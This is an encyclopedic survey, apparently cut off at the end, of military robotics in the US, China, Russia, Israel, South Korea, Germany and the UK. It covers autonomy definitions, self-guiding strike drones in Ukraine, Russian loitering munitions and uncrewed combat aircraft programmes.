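# Military robotics competition among the United States, China, Russia, Israel, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom

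## What military robots are and why these seven states build them

Military robots are machines that do military work with no person aboard. They scout, carry ammunition, clear mines and attack. They range from quadcopters that fit in a backpack to full-sized jets and submarines. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom all build them, and each watches what the others put into service.

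Definitions of military robots vary. Vestner and Lusenti, in *Great Powers’ Military Robotics* (2023), count any system that can act automatically or autonomously "based on algorithms" as a military robot. Armed forces more often speak of uncrewed systems, which are vehicles or weapon carriers with no person aboard. The term covers systems steered remotely by a person as well as those steered by their own software, and it does not specify who or what chooses the target.

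### Steering and choosing

Remote control is the simplest arrangement. A person flies the drone over a radio link or a cable while watching its camera feed, and decides when it strikes. Most drones in the war in Ukraine still work like this. One small attack drone needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to make the decision, according to *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Jamming, which blocks or drowns out the signals a drone depends on, can cut the radio link, as can hills or distance. Most drones then crash or drift off.

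Self-steering software removes part of that dependence. It can hold the course, navigate without satellites, or keep the weapon pointed at its target after the link is lost. Because the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, it is semi-autonomous, however much of the way it steers itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, includes some "fire and forget" guided missiles in this group.

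Letting software choose the target is a larger step. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. According to the legal scholar Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the common assumption is that operators load a profile of what they want hit, and the system then searches its area for matches. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) puts this uncertainty at the centre of the diplomatic dispute.

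A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it (Arab News, *‘A moral red line’?*, November 2026). The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, however, does not cover mines.

### One drone in three settings

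People debating these weapons call the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and firing the "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop an attack. When humans are out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving the attack or watching to stop it.

The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can illustrate all three settings because it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes two of them. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when the drone identifies a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts a human in the loop. Anduril has also marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone goes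 through the full sequence while someone supervises and can step in if something goes wrong. In the third setting, which is hypothetical, the same aircraft's software would go ahead without a supervisor or where jamming had cut the link.

The main difference between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or unsure, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does. The second kind still counts as an autonomous weapon system because it can fire without further human action, even though the operator may stop it. How useful the power to stop it is depends on how many seconds the operator has to act, a problem that recurs in the friendly-fire record of air defences.

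### A matter of degree

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military technology in the Pentagon, describe autonomy as a spectrum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They think much of the public debate wrongly treats it as a yes-or-no property of a machine. A weapon's place on the spectrum depends on its technology and on how people choose to use it. They would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, rather than whether it is autonomous.

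Discretion in this sense depends little on how sophisticated the software is. A drone that may attack any armoured vehicle it finds across a district for an hour has far more discretion than a ship's gun that may fire only at objects closing on the ship at missile speed, even if the drone's software is cruder. Weapons have generally used older AI methods or narrow computer-vision models. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the large language models behind chatbots would add much at present, and think these models would make weapons far harder to test.

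The Pentagon's definitions are hard to apply in the middle of the spectrum. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm, a group of drones that divide tasks among themselves by exchanging data, against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Because people chose that formation, the attack looks semi-autonomous under the definitions. But when the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the link between the human choice and what the drones destroy has become rather weak.

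Governments also disagree about whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by what its owners intend to do with it. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons said in September 2026 that the group's working description covers whatever a system "is capable of" doing, and that proposals to judge systems by their design purpose had failed. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which Sari quotes, depends instead on what the weapon "is intended to" engage. An Altius whose operator approves every strike would therefore seem to be semi-autonomous under the American definition but still fall within the UN group's description.

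### Three stages of a military decision

People also confuse the different decisions a machine can take part in. Horowitz and Kahn separate three stages. Leaders first decide to start a military operation, commanders and their staffs then work out what to attack, and finally a specific weapon is used against a target. Autonomous weapons belong to the last stage, and people have normally made many choices before anyone launches one.

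Sari shows that NATO's standard procedure for targets known in advance can involve many steps. Political leaders decide which kinds of target planners may consider. Analysts locate and describe a possible target and assess how much it matters to the enemy. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Staff then review whether the target is a lawful military objective, rank it against other targets, and assess the expected harm to civilians. Even after approval, the crew must confirm that the object they have found is the approved target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff apply the same tests in a shorter and looser form.

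At this second stage, militaries use AI decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks sources before it generates an alert, for instance by verifying that a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Sari finds that militaries now use such tools at every step of targeting, though no existing system automates the whole process.

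Neither Sari nor Horowitz and Kahn would call these systems weapons, because a person must make at least one decision between the software's output and an explosion. Bondar and Mande, however, argue that the software selects the targets and the drone only carries out the strike. They want US policy to treat software as an autonomous weapon system once it can merge sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike without an operator.

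Software that can send a drone to its target without a human decision is not decision support by anyone's definition. The disagreement is only about systems where a person approves what appears on the screen. In those cases, the label matters less than whether the operator is exercising judgment or rubber-stamping, the question de Roucy-Rochegonde raised in the Arab News report.

### Autonomy before AI

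Uncrewed vehicles and weapons that pick their own targets have largely separate histories. In the Second World War, German troops used a cable to steer the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosives, towards tanks and bunkers. Soviet crews drove teletanks by radio from another tank. By the standards above, both machines were only remote-controlled, because soldiers still made every decision.

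The other history begins with machines that steered themselves. In 1916 the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had a light-chasing "electric dog", which he promised would lead to self-guided boats and torpedoes. In the Second World War American bombers carried the Norden bombsight, which combined optics, a computer and an autopilot to fly the aircraft towards its target. Horowitz and Kahn recount that during the Vietnam War the United States dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges that people had identified as targets.

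Militaries first let machines choose targets in air defence, because a missile coming at a ship leaves a human crew too little time to respond. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, entered production in 1978, and the US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. The US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) states that Phalanx can "autonomously" search for, detect, evaluate, track and attack a threat, then check whether it has destroyed it. Britain also uses Phalanx, but its Ministry of Defence called the gun "automated" in a doctrine publication that it has since withdrawn, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a committee of the UK Parliament. More than twenty states besides the United States have adopted Phalanx.

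The Army's Patriot missile system followed in the 1980s, with semi-automatic and automatic modes. According to a specialist's history for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), it was still "very much an operator-in-the-loop system" in semi-automatic mode, but automatic mode was a large change. Many air defences offer a similar choice. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), published by Drone Wars UK, explains that a person authorises each launch in manual mode, while in automatic mode the system can sense targets and fire on them. The study cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, though that figure does not show how many ever use automatic mode.

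The two histories met in the Israeli Harpy, in service from the early 1990s. Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then destroys itself in striking a target. It could find and attack enemy radars without anyone pointing them out, and according to Just Security it was arguably an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's present definition. Radars and incoming missiles are easy to describe to a machine, however, and Sari notes that automated weapons have so far mostly been used against such plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. Machines have been choosing targets for more than forty years, so what is new is mainly the range of things the weapons can recognise and the places armies can send them.

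### Why the seven build them

All seven states build military robots partly to avoid losing people, who are expensive to train. Bondar and Mande report that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. No one would mount such an operation for a drone. The states' other reasons for building robots differ.

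The **United States** has to plan for a war on the far side of the Pacific, where it would depend on distant bases and on ships and aircraft too expensive to lose in large numbers. It could field cheaper uncrewed systems in greater numbers and replace those it lost. It also wants to stay ahead of every rival in technology, an aim Vestner and Lusenti trace to the Cold War.

**China** can mass-produce drones, and the obvious place for it to use them is around Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. According to Vestner and Lusenti, Chinese military thinkers look for ways to defeat a stronger opponent off China's coast, including through automation.

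**Russia** is at war with Ukraine and uses up the weapons it builds. In October 2025 alone, it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones (by the CSIS count) and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities.

**Israel** builds military robots because it is a small country that has fought repeated wars, in Gaza, in Lebanon and with Iran, largely with reservists whom it cannot keep from their jobs for long. **South Korea** faces a very large North Korean army while its own conscript force shrinks with the falling birth rate, so it needs machines to take over some of the guarding and patrolling. **Germany** and the **United Kingdom** let their forces run down after the Cold War and are rearming after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Drones could give them extra firepower sooner than new tanks or warships.

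Much of the evidence comes from Russia's war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande. The war has also changed assessments of Russia. In 2023 Vestner and Lusenti thought it "practically out of the high-level competition" in military robotics, partly because so few robots had appeared in its invasion. Three years later Bondar and Mande wrote that Ukraine and Russia had taken the lead over the United States in the software that links drones.

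Ukraine now fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most still depend on a radio link to an operator, but software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine there.

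## Strike drones that guide themselves to a target

Most of the small attack drones over Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by hand into the target. Terminal guidance is software that takes over the last part of that flight, so the drone can reach a target the pilot has chosen even if the radio link fails. A few newer drones also search for targets themselves.

### One attack, flown two ways

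To hit a truck behind the front using an ordinary radio link, a pilot flies the drone to where a scout has reported the truck, finds it on the video and dives at it, correcting for wind and the truck's movement. This takes skill because FPV drones, unlike consumer drones, do not steady themselves. The video can also arrive late. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, puts the delay at two to three seconds. A truck doing 50 km/h moves roughly 30 to 40 metres in that time.

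A flight with terminal guidance begins the same way but changes once the pilot has found the truck. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch, a red square closed around a truck on the screen, and the software took control of the drone. One program tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network (software trained on example images) kept correcting the truck's outline. With VGI-9, another common Ukrainian system, the drone continues its dive on its own if the link to the pilot fails, but while the link holds, the pilot can still nudge it, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour.

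Tracking software can follow any patch of the picture that stands out from its surroundings, whether a tank or a haystack, without recognising what it is. Recognition software searches the picture for shapes it has learned and labels them, for example as trucks or artillery pieces, so that the pilot can pick one. According to CSIS, the range of such software had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to as much as two kilometres in ideal conditions.

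A pilot who locks on from further away also has to decide earlier. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. If the link is lost and a bus pulls up beside the target truck during that time, nobody can call the drone off. The pilot chose the truck from a picture that may be out of date by the time of impact.

### Why the link fails near the target

Armies jam signals most heavily around the things they most want to protect. Russian units place portable jammers, each with a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, beside valuable equipment and use larger ones to disrupt signals over much wider areas. A drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot during the final approach. Unless it can finish the attack alone, it is lost. If its software has locked onto the target from a kilometre away, a small jammer beside the target makes little difference because the drone no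 longer needs commands.

In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a target 20 kilometres away that appeared to be a Russian tank. Without the drone's extra guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, and that many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock for those last seconds.

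Jamming is the main reason for the change, but there are others. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that the country's own jammers interfere with its drones. The Hornet, a strike drone from the American firm Perennial Autonomy, reaches its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellites. The same software helps in all these situations, and it also helps pilots with a perfect link hit moving vehicles.

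Armies can keep the pilot in control despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The pilot can then steer or abort until the moment of impact. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that the cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives and less time in the air. A terminal-guidance module weighs little, and The Fourth Law's costs between $50 and $100. Letting software guide the end of the flight is therefore the cheapest answer to jamming for a drone that armies expect to lose anyway.

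According to Trench Art, a newsletter that follows the war, Ukraine first adopted AI targeting on a large scale in short-range FPV drones in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

### How much the software improves the hit rate

CSIS reported that self-steering software raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on those figures. But the figures are estimates by people who use or sell the software, not results from a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without it. Crews may also save the better drones for better conditions, which would make the software look more effective than it is, or for the best-defended targets, which would make it look less effective.

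How much the software helps depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS says it makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but its own hit-rate ranges allow anything from three and a half to eight times. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software would roughly double their rate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making ordinary pilots as good as excellent ones, and soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less. CSIS also reports that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this is hardly separate evidence because the hit rates imply about the same reduction.

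The term "hit" is also fairly loose in these figures. Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable" radius, meaning the drone will probably strike the tank or trench, but perhaps not where it would do the most damage. The hit rates also do not show whether the target was what the pilot thought it was.

Crews cannot always see the result either. A Ukrainian software maker named Vovchuk told The Christian Science Monitor in November 2024 that his company could not confirm every strike on video, because high-value targets are surrounded by heavy jamming. He was sure of three destroyed tanks, out of more than 10,000 units delivered to drone manufacturers. The drones may have destroyed more, since jamming cuts the video as well as the pilot's commands, which makes the attacks where terminal guidance matters most the hardest to count. The claim that terminal guidance helps seems well supported, by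 pilots as well as manufacturers, but 70 to 80 percent is best read as a rough figure for favourable cases.

### Locking on and searching

With terminal guidance, a person selects a specific target, such as one truck. A drone that searches for its own target, given only an area and a description, is an autonomous weapon system, even if it is small and cheap. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train such systems on thousands of images to recognise broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person".

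Locking on to a target and searching for one can run on much the same equipment. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module, about the size of a bar of soap, that detects targets and locks on to them, and it is working towards a drone that flies to a zone and finds and attacks targets there by itself. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, describes a similar plan in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, in which a soldier would press a button on a smartphone and the drone would find the target, drop its explosives and assess the damage. Adding the ability to search may therefore be partly a software update, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which kind of drone carried out an attack.

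Ukrainians disagree about how autonomous their own side's drones have become. Zhluktenko says that every system now in service keeps a person significantly involved, above all in choosing the target. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, a Ukrainian analyst says that an operator guides a drone to the right area and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it independently. The strongest claim rests only on the word of the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who says that ten drones in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 cut their communications, chose Russian soldiers and killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed his account and that drones of this kind may leave no operator logs or video behind.

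Drones that lock onto a target chosen by a pilot fail in different ways from drones that search for their own. With lock-on, the pilot often makes the mistake. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns, and a tracker will follow a decoy as closely as a real target. Fog, snow and darkness degrade the camera image, and in the towns of eastern Ukraine the clutter of buildings confuses even good sensors and trained operators. A drone that loses its target in these conditions will most likely miss, which wastes the drone and may endanger people nearby.

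A drone searching for a target faces the same decoys and weather, but no one is there to reject a false match. CSIS argues that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also lists them among the main things that defeat the software. It notes that developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its tricks. A drone may therefore encounter decoys introduced after its software was last trained.

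Even accurate software can produce mostly false matches where there are few real targets. Suppose a drone recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones (these figures are invented). Over a stretch of front with 20 military trucks and two civilian cars, nearly every match is correct. Over a district further back with two military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles, the software will on average mark 1.9 of the trucks and four of the civilian vehicles, so about two matches in three are wrong. Because the same software's results depend so much on where a commander sends it, a claim about a drone's accuracy means little without a description of the area it searches.

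ZIR's makers say that their software can label civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry, but soldiers also drive vans, and a correct label does not show who is inside. Better cameras will not solve this problem, because a pilot who has watched a vehicle leave an ammunition store knows something that a single image does not contain. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares pictures with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. Another analyst cited by UNN warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could leave it threatening civilians or its own side's troops.

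### What Russia has in the air

Russia's self-guided drones are fairly well documented because Ukraine takes apart the ones it captures, though most of the evidence reaches the public through Russia's enemy.

The **Lancet** is a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, New York Times, April 2026) cites unnamed US officials as saying that Russia is building Lancets that can circle and pick targets autonomously. Bondar describes less autonomy in the Lancets already in use. A reconnaissance drone finds a possible target, and people at a ground station select it and send its position and picture to the Lancet. A Lancet operator has said in an interview that he can switch on an AI aid for the final approach that "takes over and does the job".

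ZALA says its improved software lets the Lancet strike weak points and hit fast-moving targets, and it has publicised footage of a hit on a Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the flight path looked more like a person was steering to the end. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian account, finds no real confirmation of Russia's 2023 claims of AI in the Lancet beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. The American officials may be right about a version in development, but the better evidence is that people chose the targets that Lancets have hit so far.

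The **Molniya** is much cruder. Its airframe is made of foam and plywood, and it initially cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version now comes with basic terminal guidance. The operator marks a target, and the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. Because the software does not identify the object as a tank or a tractor, it runs easily on a cheap computer, but the operator must make the whole judgment about the target.

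The **Geran**, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, is a long-range drone that normally flies to a location people chose before launch. Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says Gerans can now navigate using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). A drone can navigate automatically in this way without choosing its own target. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi flies parts of its route by itself, but its operators mostly steer the final approach by hand, whereas a self-guiding FPV drone is flown by a pilot first and then steers its own final approach.

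Some Shahed-type drones may be more autonomous. Frontliner reports that one with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system was first confirmed in combat in June 2025. The radio may still allow a person to take part. Frontliner also says the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, can detect and strike targets on its own, but it cites no wreckage or test results to support this.

The evidence for autonomous target selection is strongest for the **V2U**. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those from October and November 2025 had no modem or other communication link, but carried a computer able to run image-recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

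The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody approves the V2U's attacks, but weaker evidence that the drone chooses its own targets, since a drone that flies to a fixed point needs no radio either. For evidence that it chooses, Bondar relies on reports about the V2U's software and its behavior in the field. In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. But this happened before the versions without a modem appeared, so someone may have been directing them.

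Expert opinion has changed quickly. Bondar's own CSIS study of March 2025 found no full autonomy on the battlefield. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still held that drones with machine learning needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. V2Us without modems appeared a few months later, so earlier assessments are a poor guide to what Russia now has.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes a July 2026 strike in which a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage said operators had sent the drone to the general area and it had picked the exact target, most likely some propane tanks. They based this on drones found there and elsewhere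 in the region, which had small Nvidia computers and no antennas. As with the V2U, it is fairly clear that no pilot was steering at the end. It is unclear what the operators had told the drone to look for, and therefore whether the software made a mistake or did what they intended. The Insider shows a computer of this kind from a Molniya, so Russia may be giving that cheap, mass-produced drone the ability to search for targets too.

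### The other six states

**Israel** has had a searching munition the longest. Harpy's operators choose only the area, and the drone searches it for radar transmissions. Few civilian objects give off similar signals, so its task is much narrower than that of a drone looking for trucks with a camera. Harop, also made by Israel Aerospace Industries, has a camera as well. The company says that Harop's operator selects the target on a video feed and can break off the attack. Harop is the later drone but leaves more decisions to the operator, which suggests that armies do not always move towards less human control as the technology improves. They wanted Harop for a wider range of targets, for which it was useful to have an operator look at the target.

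**Germany's** best-known entry is the HX-2 from the Munich company Helsing. Helsing says the drone can search for a target, find it again and attack it without a continuous data link, while a human stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. If the drone loses contact, as it was designed to handle, it could attack a target nobody had approved only if the human's role is on the loop. Helsing's description allows either role, so it is unclear whether an HX-2 could make such an attack.

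In the **United States**, the operator of AeroVironment's Switchblade, a small loitering munition, picks the target on video and can call off the attack. Anduril's Altius can reportedly do more by itself, depending on its setting. The Hornet locks on to a target that a person has marked. Drawing on interviews and experience as an Army aviation officer, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, judges that American drone autonomy is improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement". This assessment describes these weapons more accurately than their marketing does.

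**China** bought Harpy from Israel, so it has long owned a drone that selects radars for itself. Its own manufacturers also offer small loitering munitions, such as the CH-901, that an operator directs over a video link. American officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. The officials did not name a munition, and they were describing a rival while the Pentagon was requesting more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. They may well be right, but their statement is about development and is not evidence that Chinese units already have such drones.

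**South Korea** is another Harpy customer, so its operators also choose only the area where that drone searches for and attacks targets. The **United Kingdom** has bought Altius drones from Anduril for Ukraine. Whether a person approves each strike depends on how Ukrainian crews set up the drones and what the drones are allowed to do after losing contact.

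## Uncrewed combat aircraft and swarms

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters, fire its missiles and come home. Air forces often call it a "loyal wingman". It is much more expensive than attack drones that destroy themselves, which have to be cheap. The US Air Force wants CCAs to carry extra sensors and weapons for fighters like the F-35, and to take risks that would otherwise fall to pilots, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

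### Who does what on a mission

Fighter pilots are busy flying their own aircraft, following their sensors and deciding when to shoot, so they can hardly steer a second jet by hand. Instead, they give it tasks and its software does the flying. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 directed a Fury, the jet Anduril builds for the US Air Force. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave high-level directives, and software on board the Fury interpreted them and carried out the manoeuvres and some simulated combat tasks. The Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres or tasks these were, or whose software flew the aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

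In an earlier trial, in February 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older jet drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for the new aircraft. The pilot's orders included flying a combat air patrol, moving to new waypoints and dealing with simulated threats, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026). A patrol order leaves the drone's software to keep the aircraft in its area, turn it at each end and avoid other jets. In the first such trial, in October 2025, the pilot used a tablet in the cockpit. A General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard, and the February trial replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22.

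In the Fury's first missile shot, in July 2026, the Air Force had an operator give the order to attack and the aircraft carry it out. According to Anduril's account, quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile* (2026), the Fury took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Anduril's Lattice software received a target's track, and the aircraft launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile after the operator ordered it to engage. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data. The test is therefore good evidence that the jet can release a missile on command, but it provides little evidence of how well the jet would find or identify an enemy aircraft.

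The Air Force statement *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026) sets a firm rule that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on a release. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if a person orders an attack on a particular target and the software then manoeuvres the aircraft into range and launches at the right moment. This is what happened in July, and it would make the Fury semi-autonomous, as the Air Force calls it. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a type of target, in which case the software would choose the target and effectively break the rule.

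The rule also makes the radio link essential. If jamming cuts the link before anyone has ordered an attack, the aircraft is not allowed to fire. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference, interrupted communications and the authorisation of weapons among the problems the Air Force still has to solve. In Ukraine, armies dealt with jamming by letting software finish an attack on a target that a pilot had already chosen. This would help a Fury only if it lost the link after receiving the order to attack.

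The aircraft's autonomy depends on software that the Air Force buys separately. Six companies hold places in a six-year vendor pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have begun competing directly. Military Times reports that the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. Because the government owns the underlying architecture, it can move software from one type of jet to another. New software could therefore change a Fury's behaviour a great deal without any visible change to the aircraft.

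### How far the programmes have got

Displaying an aircraft proves only that someone has built an airframe, or the shell of one. Flight tests, weapon tests, series production and service with an ordinary unit each prove more.

| Aircraft | State | Furthest stage shown in public | Still to come, or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fury (FQ-44A) | United States | Series production and a missile test | Service in a combat squadron |
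| Vengeance (FQ-42A) | United States | Production order and missile test | Service in a combat squadron |
| GJ-11 | China | Unit service and a weapon test | Fleet size, degree of autonomy |
| FH-97A | China | Flight tests | Weapon test, confirmed service |
| S-70 | Russia | Flight, including over Ukraine | Confirmed service in numbers |
| Brontanax | United Kingdom | Preparation for ground and flight tests | First flight, planned for 2027 |

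**United States.** General Atomics' Vengeance first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's Fury in October. The Air Force moved quickly, ordering both into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile. A Vengeance had crashed earlier that year, temporarily interrupting tests of the model, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026).

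The Vengeance fired its first missile in November. Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the missile came from an internal bay, whereas the Fury can carry weapons only under its wings. Missiles carried under the wings reflect radar, so the Vengeance should be harder to detect when armed. This could matter a lot for aircraft that the U.S. Air Force plans to send ahead of its pilots.

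Production of the Fury is further along. Anduril began assembling it in March 2026 at Arsenal-1, a new plant near Columbus, Ohio, after building small numbers in California. *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (Stone, 2026) describes an aircraft designed to be easy to make, with aluminium instead of titanium, composite techniques from pleasure-boat makers, and a business-jet engine that already has suppliers and mechanics.

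The first Ohio-built Fury came off the line on 27 July, four months after work began. The manager in charge told reporters that the plant could build up to 12 a month across three shifts, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). That is consistent with the capacity of 150 a year reported in Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). The plant had about 140 workers at the time, and Anduril had not said how many Furies it would actually build there.

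In June the Air Force spoke of having more than 150 aircraft of both types by the end of the decade. By October it was aiming for 500 by 2032 and eventually 1,000. At full capacity, the Ohio line alone could build 500 in about three and a half years if it had the orders, workers and parts. The jets are not yet in service with a combat squadron. So far their users have mainly been test teams and an Experimental Operations Unit, which flew several sorties from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada during a summer exercise.

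**China.** The parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included wingman drones, "air superiority" drones, armed reconnaissance drones and uncrewed helicopters for ships, none of which the public had seen before. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, credits the aircraft with stealth attacks and "autonomous collaboration". Frenkel and colleagues found that the parade led American officials to conclude that their own programme was behind. But observers can learn very little from a parade about an aircraft's software, or even its purpose.

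One of the parade aircraft reappeared in December 2026 on the exhibition ground at Zhuhai, where China holds its main air show. Its designation was still secret after fifteen months. Chinese commentators inferred from its pointed nose, top-mounted air intake and V-shaped tail that it was designed to evade radar, and thought it could be a loyal wingman. Another stealthy aircraft, which the public had not seen before, was on the same ground. The military commentator Fu Qianshao considered whether it was a wingman, a reconnaissance drone or a practice target for other aircraft, without reaching a conclusion. Since an aircraft's shape may not reveal even whether it is meant for combat or target practice, it is unlikely to reveal how autonomous the aircraft is.

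Feihong, the maker of the FH-97A, showed related designs in 2021 and 2022 and has now brought what looks like a full-sized aircraft to Zhuhai. Images also show an FH-97A taking off from a runway. Feihong says the aircraft has internal weapons bays for missions against aircraft and ground targets. Photographs show Chinese air force markings on it, but UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026) notes that these do not prove it has entered service.

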